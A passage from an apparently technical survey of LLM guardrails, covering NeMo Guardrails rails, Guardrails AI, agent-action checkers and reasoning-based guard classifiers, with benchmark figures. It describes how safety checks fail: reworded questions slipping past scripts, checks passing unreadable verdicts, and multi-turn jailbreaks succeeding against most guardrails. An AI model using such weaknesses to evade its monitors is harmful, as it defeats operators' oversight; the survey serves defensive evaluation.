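A script can still work better than general instructions to the model. NVIDIA's *Topical Rails* gives an example with a bot that answers questions about a company's policies. With only general instructions, the bot declined a direct question about cooking an apple pie, but not a reworded version. After NVIDIA added a flow for questions about cooking, the bot declined the reworded question too. The example covers only one request, so it doesn't measure how much scripts help in general. It does show why fixed text is useful, because NVIDIA let the model word the refusal, and the model also confirmed a claim about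 company policy that the user had made in the question.

### Yes-or-no checks

NVIDIA calls each programmed rule or check a rail. Besides flows, the original toolkit came with rails that call a language model to check a message or a reply.

Input and output moderation each prompt the model with a yes-or-no question. For replies, the question in the 2023 version was "Is this output legal, ethical and not harmful to any person?" The prompted model acts as a classifier, like Llama Guard, but it is a general-purpose model with a one-sentence safety policy. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes the same design in the newer toolkit, where the model must answer "yes" if the toolkit should block the message. The developer can change the question to suit the application, so the bank could ask whether a reply recommends a particular investment. But a one-word answer gives no score, so a developer who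 wants fewer false alarms can't adjust a threshold and has to reword the question and test it again.

Errors can also arise when the model's answer is turned into a decision. The published 2023 code for the output check blocked a reply if the letters "no" appeared anywhere in the model's answer. Otherwise it let the reply through, even if the answer was empty.

The fact-checking rail is for applications that answer from documents. The model receives the relevant passage and the reply, and checks whether the passage supports the reply. If the bank's price list gives the fee for a replacement card as $15 and the assistant says $10, the model should answer "no". The developer decides what happens after a "no". In one sample script, the toolkit withdraws the reply and displays a message that the answer is unknown.

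When there is no document to check against, the toolkit can look for signs that the model is making something up. It sends the model the same question several times, with settings that encourage varied answers, and then uses another model call to check whether one of the answers agrees with the rest. If a customer asks when the bank opened its first branch and the answers are 1911, 1934 and 1952, the disagreement suggests that the date is made up. Three answers of 1934 would pass, even if that date were wrong. With three answers and one comparison, the check takes four model calls instead of one. The sample script for it keeps a flagged reply and adds a warning.

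### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit on models that are long out of date, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores are weak evidence of how well the toolkit would work with a current model, but they show which parts of the design need care.

For the scripted dialogue, they used 231 messages covering 77 kinds of banking request, with at most three messages of each kind. The number of examples made a large difference. These are the results for text-davinci-003 when the standard phrase had to match exactly:

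| Examples available for each phrase | Correct phrase | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 65% | 73% |
| All | 77% | 83% |

The model got the next step right more often than the phrase, presumably because it could still propose a sensible step after writing a phrase that didn't match.

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the exact phrase only 38% of the time because it tended to vary the wording. In the bank's case, "ask for financial advice" would not match "ask for investment advice", and the question about the technology fund would bypass the script. When Rebedea and colleagues also accepted phrases that were close enough in meaning, the figure rose to 73%. This again requires a threshold, which they set at 0.6. If the bank set it too low, a general question about funds might trigger the referral to an adviser.

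In the best result, 84% of next steps were correct, so about 37 of the 231 messages led to the wrong step. Two smaller open models, Falcon 7B and Llama 2 13B, reached 78%. Every message belonged to one of the 77 scripted kinds, so the test didn't measure how often an unrelated message mistakenly triggers a flow.

The moderation test had 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts blocked, then the percentage of helpful ones blocked.

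| Model | No checks | Input check only | Input and output checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 24 / 0 | 87 / 3 | 97 / 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93 / 0 | – | about 99 / 2 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rise from 93% to about 99% is a difference of six prompts. The two helpful prompts that it blocked are consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 7%. The older model gained much more. It answered three quarters of the harmful prompts sent to it directly, yet apparently the same model flagged most of them when the toolkit prompted it to judge them. The value of a moderation rail therefore depends heavily on how many harmful prompts the protected model already refuses.

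The test of the check for invented answers was smaller still, with 20 questions based on false premises, such as "When was the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico established?" GPT-3.5 Turbo alone declined to answer or expressed doubt on 13 of them (65%), and adding the check raised the number handled to 19 (95%). An appendix to the same paper gives the gain as 25%, which doesn't match. With text-davinci-003, which never declined by itself, the check caught 70%. Every question was unanswerable, so the test can't measure how often the check casts doubt on a correct answer.

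The fact-checking rail was about 80% accurate on a test set in which the source text supported half the answers. In use, it could raise many false alarms. If 5% of the bank's replies were unsupported and the rail misjudged 20% of both supported and unsupported replies, it would correctly flag 40 replies in every thousand and wrongly flag 190.

Rebedea and colleagues advise developers to avoid using the toolkit as a stand-alone solution where possible, especially for safety. They recommend combining it with a model that already refuses harmful requests, and describe their sample applications as demonstrations, not ready-made safety features. The figures for text-davinci-003 come from 200 ordinary prompts, so they offer little evidence of whether the rails can make up for a weak model against determined attackers.

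### The cost of extra calls

Each of the three stages depends on the result of the one before, so the toolkit must run them in order. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that a reply from their system took about three times as long as an ordinary one and cost about three times as much.

More recent figures are similar. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* records the GPT-4o mini calls for two messages. A greeting with a scripted reply took one call, 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens. "What is the capital of France?", which had no script, took three calls, 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens. The call that generated the answer took 0.53 seconds, so the two earlier calls accounted for most of the wait. In the apple-pie demonstration, which had a scripted step, a refusal written by the model and checks on input and output, the toolkit made four calls in 3.04 seconds.

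Suppose the bank receives a million messages and 5% of them ask for investment advice. With the script above, 50,000 messages need one call each and 950,000 need three, for a total of 2.9 million calls. Without the toolkit, the bank would need a million. If the bank wrote flows with fixed replies for half of the other messages, the total would fall to 1.95 million. More scripting reduces the number of calls, but someone has to write and maintain the scripts.

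NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes two settings that further reduce the number of calls. With one, the toolkit asks the model for the phrase, the next step and the reply in a single call. It makes a second call if a script then requires a different step and has no fixed text for it. With the other, the toolkit skips the model in the first stage and takes the phrase of the closest example, so the bank's referral to an adviser would need no call to a language model. However, the closest example may not be the right one, particularly for a short message like "Which one would you pick?", whose meaning depends on the rest of the conversation. Both settings are off in the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*.

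### The toolkit in 2026

The library now does more than run scripts. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of rail: input rails check messages to the model, output rails check its replies, dialog rails are the scripted flows, retrieval rails filter documents before the model uses them, and execution rails check the use of external tools. NVIDIA describes input and output rails as the most common. According to its *Architecture Overview*, these can use dedicated guard models or other companies' moderation services for the checks instead of the protected model.

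NVIDIA has also built a faster engine called IORails. Version 0.21.0 introduced it as an option for running safety checks in parallel, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. It handles input, output and tool checks but not scripted dialogue. The recommended way of starting the library now uses IORails whenever the configuration allows it, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*. Otherwise the application runs on the older engine, which supports every type of rail. Adding even the bank's short script would move its whole assistant to the older engine.

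The bank would then lose some useful features. IORails can start generating a reply while the input checks run, and discard the reply if a check blocks the message. If the check and the reply each take half a second, the customer waits half a second instead of a full one. This wastes a reply whenever a check blocks a message, but the waste is tiny if only 100 messages in a million are harmful. But IORails doesn't track a conversation's state, so it couldn't run a flow that offers an adviser, waits for the customer to accept and then books a call.

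Developers who mainly want to keep a bot on its subject can now use a classifier instead of a script. NVIDIA's TopicControl, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, reads a written description of the permitted and forbidden topics along with the conversation so far, then labels the latest message as on-topic or off-topic. The bank would replace its list of example messages with a paragraph about investment advice. But the label doesn't identify which rule the customer has broken, so the bank would need something else to distinguish the question about the technology fund, which should lead to an adviser, from a request for a poem.

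Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but on both engines the output rails check only the final answer. If an application shows the reasoning to its users, they see text that the output rails haven't checked.

### Keeping the scripts working

Scripts need updating as customers, products and rules change. An assistant that handles 77 kinds of request needs more than 200 example messages to have three for each kind, and a new product may require new phrases and flows. In *AI Ethics by Design*, Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024) argue that predefined dialogue paths may be too rigid for companies whose regulations change quickly. They add that the long prompts raise costs and leave less room for the user's input. All three work with the company Preamble, and they propose their own framework in the paper.

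Their point about prompts is fair, because even the one-word greeting in NVIDIA's example used 524 tokens. The charge of rigidity is less convincing. If a regulator changed the definition of investment advice, the bank could edit a few lines of text without retraining anything. The model also still answers messages that no script covers. It is harder to know whether the examples cover the ways customers actually phrase their questions.

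According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, developers who had written their own flows around certain outside moderation services had to rename the actions in those flows for version 0.24.0. That version also removed a setting that translated the results of custom checks into decisions, so developers who relied on it had to rewrite those checks. Colang has two versions. The library has supported the second since version 0.8, but the first remains the default until the second leaves beta, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*.

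Some of the fixes in version 0.24.0 are for checks that could fail unnoticed. Previously, IORails could count a check as passed if it couldn't interpret the safety model's verdict. The toolkit's server could also return a pass when the checks a developer had requested couldn't run on the messages supplied. After each upgrade, it would be sensible for a bank to send the pipeline some messages that it ought to block. NVIDIA provides a testing tool that runs a set of conversations through a configuration and reports the delay, the number of calls and tokens, and how often the results comply with the policy. A language model judges compliance, so the bank would still have to check some of the verdicts by hand.

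### Guardrails AI: checking the reply against a specification

Guardrails AI is a separate open-source toolkit that focuses on the finished reply. As Dong and colleagues described it in 2024, the developer writes a specification of what the model's output must look like, and the toolkit checks each output against it. If an output fails, the toolkit can send the model a corrective prompt and check the new output.

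Suppose the bank's software needs every reply to contain text for the customer and a "yes" or "no" field showing whether an adviser should follow up. If the model writes "maybe" in that field, the toolkit can report the error to the model and request a valid value. Each retry requires another model call. If one output in ten fails, including retries, the average is about 1.11 calls per reply, far fewer than the three NeMo Guardrails makes for an unscripted message. However, customers whose replies fail have to wait for the retries.

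An ordinary program can check the format exactly, but it can't determine whether the text for the customer amounts to investment advice. Developers can add classifiers to Guardrails AI for such judgments, but these make the same sorts of mistakes as other classifiers. Asking the model again also works better for some failures than others. A model can easily correct an invalid field and may manage to rewrite a recommendation as general information, but if the reply explains how to forge a document, the bank would do better to block it. Developers can combine Guardrails AI with NeMo Guardrails through an integration that NVIDIA has added to its library.

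### Pipelines that check an agent's actions

An agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to take actions. If the bank lets its assistant change phone numbers and transfer money, the assistant can reply politely while doing something harmful, so checking only the text isn't enough.

NeMo Guardrails can check both the model's requests to use a tool and the results. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes a service, built on the toolkit, that applies the same rails to different agents' tool calls, so developers need to define the rails only once. The service can also check a message or a tool's output without having the model generate a reply.

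Two research systems, GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, start from a written policy instead of a developer's script. According to *guardscope*, GuardAgent turns a request for a safeguard into program code that checks another agent's actions. The bank might have a rule that call-centre staff can view balances but can't change customers' addresses. GuardAgent would then have to write code that compares the employee's role with the action the agent is about to take. This code can apply the rule the same way each time, while a prompted model might not.

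ShieldAgent extracts verifiable rules from policy documents, then evaluates whole sequences of actions against them. Some violations are visible only in a sequence. Suppose the bank's policy requires the assistant to verify a customer's identity before changing a phone number. The change looks the same whether or not the assistant verified the customer, so a check has to cover the earlier actions too. The rule must also be extracted correctly. If the extracted version loses the word "before", the system could accept a change even though the assistant verified the customer only afterwards. The bank would therefore need someone who knows the policy to review the extracted rules, much as it would review a Colang script.

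## GuardReasoner and LeanGuard: does a classifier do better if it reasons first?

Most of the guard models described so far output a label immediately. Others write a chain of thought, usually a few short steps, before the label. They are still classifiers, because the application acts on the label. Like structured pipelines, they handle each message in steps, but the model writes the steps rather than a developer.

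Suppose our bank's assistant answers the question about the technology fund with "Yes, I'd move all of it." A reasoning guard might write that the customer named a sum and a type of fund, that the reply tells the customer what to do, and that the policy forbids personal recommendations, before writing "harmful". These steps might help the guard connect the reply with the question and the rule, but they add a few hundred tokens to every check.

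### How GuardReasoner learns to reason

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained the reasoning guard that later studies most often use for comparison. They started from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained them in three stages:

1. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning. For each of 127,544 examples from WildGuard's training set and three others, it received the message, the reply and the correct labels, and wrote the steps that lead to those labels. The average was 3.6 steps.
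2. The Llama models learned to write this reasoning, followed by the same three verdicts that WildGuard gives.
3. The trained guard answered each example several times. Where it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, further training made the correct outputs more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Examples that it got wrong more often counted slightly more.

The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.1 over the three tasks, compared with 82.0 for WildGuard and about 63 for Llama Guard 3. The smallest version scored 81.8, nearly matching WildGuard with a seventh of the parameters.

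To isolate the effect of reasoning, Liu and colleagues also trained guards on the same data with only the labels. These scored 74.7 with 1 billion parameters and 67.5 with 8 billion, so reasoning seemed to add 7 to 17 points. However, the larger model's much lower score is odd. An 8-billion-parameter guard trained on the labels in WildGuard's data alone scored 78.9, so adding more data apparently lowered the score by 11 points. Something probably went wrong in training the label-only guards, which would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning.

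### Small gains on familiar rules, larger ones on new rules

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a better comparison. They trained the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on WildGuard's data both with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning, and filters caught passages that were rambling or revealed the correct label.

They tested the guards on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies supplied in the prompt. One set, DynaGuardrail, includes bans on financial and tax advice. The other, CoSApien, has policies that can contradict ordinary safety rules, such as one for a game that permits slurs. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100.

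| Training | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Both modes, with reasoning switched off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Both modes, with reasoning switched on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Reasoning added less than one point on the standard benchmarks and 3.3 points on custom policies. One sentence of reasoning was enough for the standard benchmarks, but it lost most of the gain on custom policies. Full reasoning increased the average time per text from 19 milliseconds to about 51, while one sentence increased it to about 26.

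The last two rows come from a guard trained with reasoning on half its examples and only labels on the other half. On the standard benchmarks, it did as well with reasoning switched off as with it on, and better than the guard trained only on labels. For familiar rules, then, the benefit may come from training on reasoning, and the guard needn't write any when it checks a message.

Training on 5,000 examples gave results that match those from the full set, which would help a developer with little data. But the published tables don't include a label-only guard trained on the same 5,000 examples, so they don't show whether reasoning reduced the amount of data needed.

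Nearly all of the custom-policy gain came from CoSApien, where F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2, while on DynaGuardrail it rose only from 87.1 to 87.6. The largest improvement was on the game policy, from 72.0 to 86.5, which suggests that reasoning helps most when a policy permits something the guard has learned to flag. CoSApien scores vary between runs, though, with a standard deviation of about two points.

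The test most relevant to our bank is the ban on financial advice, where reasoning raised F1 from 83.6 to 85.5. When Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, reasoning lowered that score from 82.3 to 77.6 and the score for the ban on tax advice from 87.4 to 74.5. Gemma's average on custom policies rose only from 83.1 to 83.4, while its average on standard benchmarks rose by 2.3 points. The larger gain on custom policies therefore appeared in only one model.

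### LeanGuard removes the reasoning and keeps the rest

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested GuardReasoner's approach by training Llama 3.2 1B on the same examples with and without the reasoning, keeping everything else fixed. Averaged over three training runs, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The published GuardReasoner 1B, which also had the extra training on hard examples, scored 82.05 on the same tests.

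The label-only score of 81.42 is nearly seven points above the 74.7 that Liu and colleagues reported for their own label-only guard with 1 billion parameters, so most of GuardReasoner's apparent advantage at that size came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. It averaged 82.90, ahead of GuardReasoner 1B and slightly ahead of the 82.50 that Liu and colleagues reported for GuardReasoner 3B. GuardReasoner 8B, which Na left out of the comparison, has a published average of 84.1, about a point higher than LeanGuard's. A larger label-only guard might close that gap, but Na did not train one.

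Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's compute. This assumes that the reasoning guard reprocesses the whole input for every token of reasoning, but language models normally store their work on earlier tokens. If a message and reply total 500 tokens and the reasoning adds 250, a reasoning guard that stores its work processes 750 tokens and LeanGuard processes 500. After adjusting for model size (the reasoning guard has 1.24 billion parameters), LeanGuard needs about a fifth of the compute. The difference in delay can be much greater, because the reasoning guard has to write its 250 tokens one after another.

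Other comparisons also show little benefit from reasoning on standard benchmarks. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters averaged 77.3 on harmful replies, against 76.6 for a reasoning guard with 3 billion. The reasoning guards scored slightly higher on three of the smaller text datasets.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained guards on three datasets and tested each on all three. With ordinary training, guards that reasoned first scored lower than guards that didn't in all nine tests. A likely cause is that ordinary training weights the error on every output token equally. If the guard writes 300 tokens of reasoning and one for the label, the label gets only 0.3% of the weight.

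Their own guard, ARBITER, writes the best cases for calling a message safe and for calling it unsafe, then compares them. They trained it with a new method that gives the label much more weight, and it beat the ordinary label-only guard in eight of nine tests. But they never used that method to train a guard without reasoning, so the improvement may come more from the method than from the reasoning.

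### Does the reasoning determine the verdict?

Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input and took the majority verdict. This changed the original verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the guard starts writing, and that the reasoning merely justifies it.

Stable verdicts alone don't prove this, since sound reasoning would also reach the same answer each time. Na's stronger evidence comes from a probe trained to predict the verdict from the guard's activations at the end of the reasoning. The probe's average confidence was almost the same, about 0.67, when it was applied near the beginning.

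*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found instead that guards can grow more confident in a false alarm as they reason. The researchers interrupted guards after each token of reasoning and measured the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average for all harmless messages that guards wrongly flagged also rose steadily. Both findings could be true if reasoning leaves most verdicts unchanged but leads guards to confidently flag a minority of harmless messages.

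### Why near-certain scores reduce recall

These confident mistakes do the most damage when an operator wants few false positives. After a guard has written a paragraph explaining why a message is harmful, the label "harmful" is almost certain to follow. Its probability then mostly reflects agreement with the paragraph rather than how doubtful the case was. Correct and incorrect flags both score close to 1, so no threshold separates them well.

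Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning first improved the overall accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GuardReasoner's data. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 76.9% of harmful texts (its recall) and 15.3% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

Suppose the operator can accept only 10 false flags, a rate of 1%. The operator then has to raise the threshold until 143 of the 153 false flags disappear. Many of these have scores as high as the correct flags, so the higher threshold also removes most of the correct flags, leaving about 138. At the same false-flag rate, the classifier keeps about 400 correct flags if it doesn't reason first.

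In Na's comparison, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. LeanGuard also has a different architecture, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but the Apple study found nearly as large a gap between the two modes.

Both guards miss more than half of the harmful items at this rate. If the bank received a million messages and 100 were harmful, LeanGuard would catch about 45 and the reasoning guard about 10. Each would also wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless messages.

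The benchmarks may make both guards look worse than they are. Some of their harmless items deliberately resemble harmful ones, and others are mislabelled. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, checked the labels in a collection of similar datasets and found about 3% wrong. If 1% of the items labelled harmless were actually harmful, a perfect guard would give them high scores and could reach its limit on false flags with those items alone. The result also depends heavily on the test set. On other prompts, WildGuard's recall was at least 97.5% at the same false-flag rate.

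Chegini and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They asked a guard to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. With reasoning, this gave an average recall of 15.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. Using the probability of the verdict gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without, so stated confidence was no substitute. One problem is that models choose from a few round numbers, which leaves the operator little room to adjust the threshold.
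- They told the guard to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised one reasoning guard's recall from 21.5% to 40.1%, but guards without reasoning still did better overall.
- They averaged the scores with and without reasoning. On a test of whether answers about COVID-19 matched their source documents, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average.

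The COVID-19 test is an exception. Reasoning helped there even at a strict threshold, because it produced few false positives to begin with. A bank that checks its assistant's answers against a price list might see a similar benefit. But Chegini and colleagues tested averaging only on this kind of fact-checking, not on harmful messages. Averaging also requires running the guard both with and without reasoning.

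### Policies supplied at run time

The NVIDIA and LeanGuard results conflict less than they seem to, because on standard benchmarks Sreedhar and colleagues found that reasoning added 0.9 points and Na found essentially no gain. These benchmarks mostly test quick judgements about short texts. Na found that a single weighted sum of the encoder's internal numbers already separated harmful from harmless texts well, scoring 0.926 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That would leave little room for reasoning to improve the result.

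Na did not test unfamiliar policies, but expects reasoning to help more with rules that require several steps. Suppose the bank lets its assistant recommend a savings account to anyone, but an investment only if the customer has already spoken to an adviser and the fund is on an approved list. To apply this rule, a guard has to identify the product, look for the earlier conversation and check the list. A guard that must decide immediately could easily overlook one of these conditions.

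Such reasoning fits most naturally in guards that read the operator's policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reasons about the policy and the text together before it answers.

Giving a classifier the policy matters more than having it reason first. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a custom policy, averaged 68.8 on NVIDIA's custom-policy tests. The label-only guard that NVIDIA trained on WildGuard's data takes the policy as input and averaged 84.5. Their different base models may account for some of this 15.7-point gap, but the gap is much larger than the 3.3 points that reasoning added.

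A guard can also follow a new rule without writing any reasoning. Shieldstral answers its yes-or-no question immediately, yet it matched gpt-oss-safeguard on Mistral's text benchmarks. But Mistral trained it on far more examples than a bank could collect, so reasoning may still be the more practical way to adapt a guard with little data.

A small amount of relevant data may also help. Sreedhar and colleagues added training examples from a set of 1,080 conversations, each with instructions about which topics to allow. The average score on custom policies rose from 87.1 to 89.3 for a guard with full reasoning, and from 85.4 to 87.6 for one that wrote a single sentence of reasoning. With the added examples, the single-sentence guard almost reached the 87.8 that full reasoning scored without them.

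The bank could sensibly use a guard with both modes, answering immediately under its familiar safety policy and reasoning only when it applies a new or complicated rule. Given the results for financial advice on Gemma, the bank should first test whether reasoning improves the verdicts on its own conversations.

### Reasoning without writing it out

Since most of the delay comes from writing out the reasoning, several groups in 2026 tried to make classifiers reason without writing text. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) introduces one such classifier, CoLaGuard. An ordinary language model converts its activations into a token, then reads that token to produce the next one. While reasoning, CoLaGuard instead feeds its activations back in directly, blended with a mixture of the tokens it was most likely to write.

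Training starts with fully written reasoning from GuardReasoner's data. It then replaces the first written step with hidden steps, then the first two, and so on, until six hidden steps have replaced all the text. Sai and colleagues chose six because about 80% of the examples had six or fewer written steps.

The 8-billion-parameter CoLaGuard averaged 83.78, about the same as GuardReasoner's 83.77, and was 12.9 times faster. When Sai and colleagues removed the hidden steps from the finished guard, its average fell to 80.92, so the guard does use them. But this doesn't show that a guard trained without them would do worse. The main comparison lacks a label-only guard trained on the same data, which might have done about as well, judging by Na's results. Sai and colleagues also left custom policies, where reasoning has the best chance of helping, for future work.

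LR-GUARD, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), processes all its hidden steps at once. It adds 32 special tokens to the end of the prompt: 8 for the safe interpretation, 8 for the unsafe one and 16 for comparing them. Training pushes the activations at these tokens to resemble those ARBITER produces while writing its reasoning. LR-GUARD scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine tests. It was also 19.4 times faster when processing one message at a time and 10.9 times faster with 50 at once.

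| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Output | Milliseconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Reasoning and verdict | 4,408 |
| CoLaGuard | Verdict | 342 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Verdict | 111 |
| ARBITER | Reasoning, verdict and evidence | 9,821 |
| LR-GUARD | Verdict and evidence | 505 |
| LR-GUARD | One-word verdict | 70 |

Sai and colleagues measured the first three rows, and Islam and colleagues measured the rest. Both teams used the same type of GPU, but their settings may differ, so comparisons between their results are only approximate. LR-GUARD's speed-up is larger partly because ARBITER is so slow. CoLaGuard still takes about three times as long as Llama Guard 3, which is much less accurate on these benchmarks.

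Liu and colleagues reported only 36 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner 8B. A single GPU couldn't generate 260 tokens one after another in that time, so the figure must be an average over many queries running together. It is useful for estimating hardware costs, but a customer sending one query would wait closer to the four seconds shown in the table.

### The value of a written explanation

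A written explanation can be useful even if it doesn't improve the verdict. A bank employee who reviews flagged replies might read that one "tells the customer to put all their savings into one fund" and check this against the conversation in seconds. How the guard reached its verdict hardly matters here, as long as the explanation points to something the employee can verify.

An engineer who reads a guard's written reasoning may not learn the actual reason it keeps flagging general questions about funds. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training examples after seeing the correct labels, so the guards learned from justifications of known answers. Islam and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a model's reasoning looked plausible but did not reflect how it reached its decision.

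Explanations can also persuade people of a wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues asked three people to relabel cases that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, and showed them its verdicts and explanations. With the revised labels, GuardReasoner 8B's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations help people find labelling mistakes. Some of the original labels probably were wrong, but the reviewers saw only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, and its explanations may have swayed them. A fairer test would have included cases it got right and hidden the explanations from some reviewers.

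ARBITER's explanations are easier to test because they list the words that made the message unsafe. An engineer can delete those words and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, something else must have been enough to produce it.

Hidden reasoning leaves no text to inspect, which Sai and colleagues warn could make biases inherited from the training data harder to detect. LR-GUARD can reconstruct a readable version on request from its saved internal state. In tests, the reconstructions closely resembled what ARBITER had written for the same messages. But LR-GUARD writes them after the verdict and never uses them to reach it, so the resemblance doesn't establish why LR-GUARD decided as it did.

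The reconstruction does at least reduce the average time spent on explanations. It increases the total time for a single message from about 505 to 2,800 milliseconds, but if the bank requested it only for the 1% of messages that the guard flagged, the average across all messages would be about 528 milliseconds.

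## How the three families compare in effectiveness, cost and flexibility

The three families differ in the access they need, the work they add to each message and what they can do once they find a problem. Most figures in this table are for systems described above, and other systems in the same family can differ widely.

| | Classifiers | Activation steering | Structured pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
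| Access to the protected model | Only its text; a probe also needs its activations | Reading and changing its activations | Ordinary calls, plus control of the conversation |
| Extra model calls | One to a guard model; none for a probe | None | Up to two for scripted dialogue in NeMo Guardrails, plus about one per check |
| Extra delay | About 30–70 milliseconds for a small guard; up to several seconds if it reasons first | A few milliseconds per corrected token | About 1.3 seconds for an unscripted message |
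| Extra memory | About 15 gigabytes for a guard with 7–8 billion parameters; almost none for a probe | Kilobytes for a vector; tens of megabytes per layer for AlphaSteer's matrix | Little, if the protected model also does the checks |
| Possible responses | Whatever the application attaches to the label, such as blocking or a fixed reply | A changed reply, usually a refusal | Blocking, fixed wording, a redirection, or a further step such as booking a call |
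| To change a rule | Edit the policy in the prompt, or retrain a model that takes no policy | Collect examples, make a vector and set a threshold | Edit the script and its example messages |
| Typical failures | Missing disguised harm; flagging harmless look-alikes | Refusing harmless requests unlike the training examples; weakening the model | Matching a message to the wrong script, or to none |

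Cost varies as much within a family as between families, since a probe and a reasoning guard are both classifiers.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors made for harmless purposes, such as getting replies in a set data format, left all three models in the study more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A developer might not think to test for this, but if our bank steered its assistant towards tidier output, it would have to repeat its security tests.

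The table has no row for effectiveness because no study discussed here tests all three families. Four studies compare different kinds of guardrails, but none of them tests steering.

### Classifiers of different kinds under the same attacks

In a 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues classified guardrails along six dimensions and tested nine guardrails in 13 set-ups. They used nine kinds of attack on two protected models, Llama 3 8B and the older Vicuna 13B, which refuses far fewer attacks on its own. Most of the guardrails tested were text classifiers, but two, GradSafe and GradientCuff, look for signs of an attack in the protected model's gradients, which measure how its output would change if its input or parameters changed slightly. The survey classified NeMo Guardrails but did not test it.

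The table gives results for six guardrails that check the prompt. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3 | Attacks that succeeded, Vicuna | Attacks that passed the guardrail, Llama 3 | Attacks that passed the guardrail, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – | – |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 15.6% | 28.0% | 27.4% |
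| WildGuard | 14.3% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 26.9% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 64.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 50.6% | 70.4% | 80.2% |

GradientCuff and WildGuard look equally good on Llama 3, but on Vicuna GradientCuff let through more than half of the attacks, while the share that WildGuard let through didn't change. Wang and colleagues explain that gradient-based guardrails depend on how well the developer trained the protected model for safety. CAST added the most refusals on models with little safety training, which suggests that steering doesn't share this weakness, even though it also works through the model's internals.

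Three of the nine attacks adapted to the guarded system. The most effective of these worked over several turns. It succeeded at least 85% of the time in 12 of the 13 set-ups on Llama 3, and at least 90% of the time in all 13 on Vicuna. A bank that chose WildGuard for its average of 14.3% would have little protection against an attacker using this method.

WildGuard raised fewer false alarms when it read the model's reply as well as the prompt. It wrongly flagged less than 5% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with more than 10% when it read only the prompt. Checking both is slower, however, and slightly more attacks on Llama 3 succeeded (15.8%).

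Wang and colleagues also combined five equally weighted measures into one score: attack success, attacks passed, delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard, a very small classifier, came first. The prompt-checking form of GuardReasoner allowed the fewest successful attacks but came last because it was slow and used the most memory. On the average of the two security measures alone, Prompt Guard ranks ninth, and the form of GuardReasoner that also checks the reply ranks first. The overall ranking therefore reflects the choice of weights more than which guardrail a particular application needs.

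Kumar and colleagues compared 22 set-ups, including moderation services, small BERT-type classifiers, guard models and four general-purpose models prompted as judges. They used fixed sets of prompts, so no attacker could adapt. The averages below are calculated from their published F1 scores, separately for five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts.

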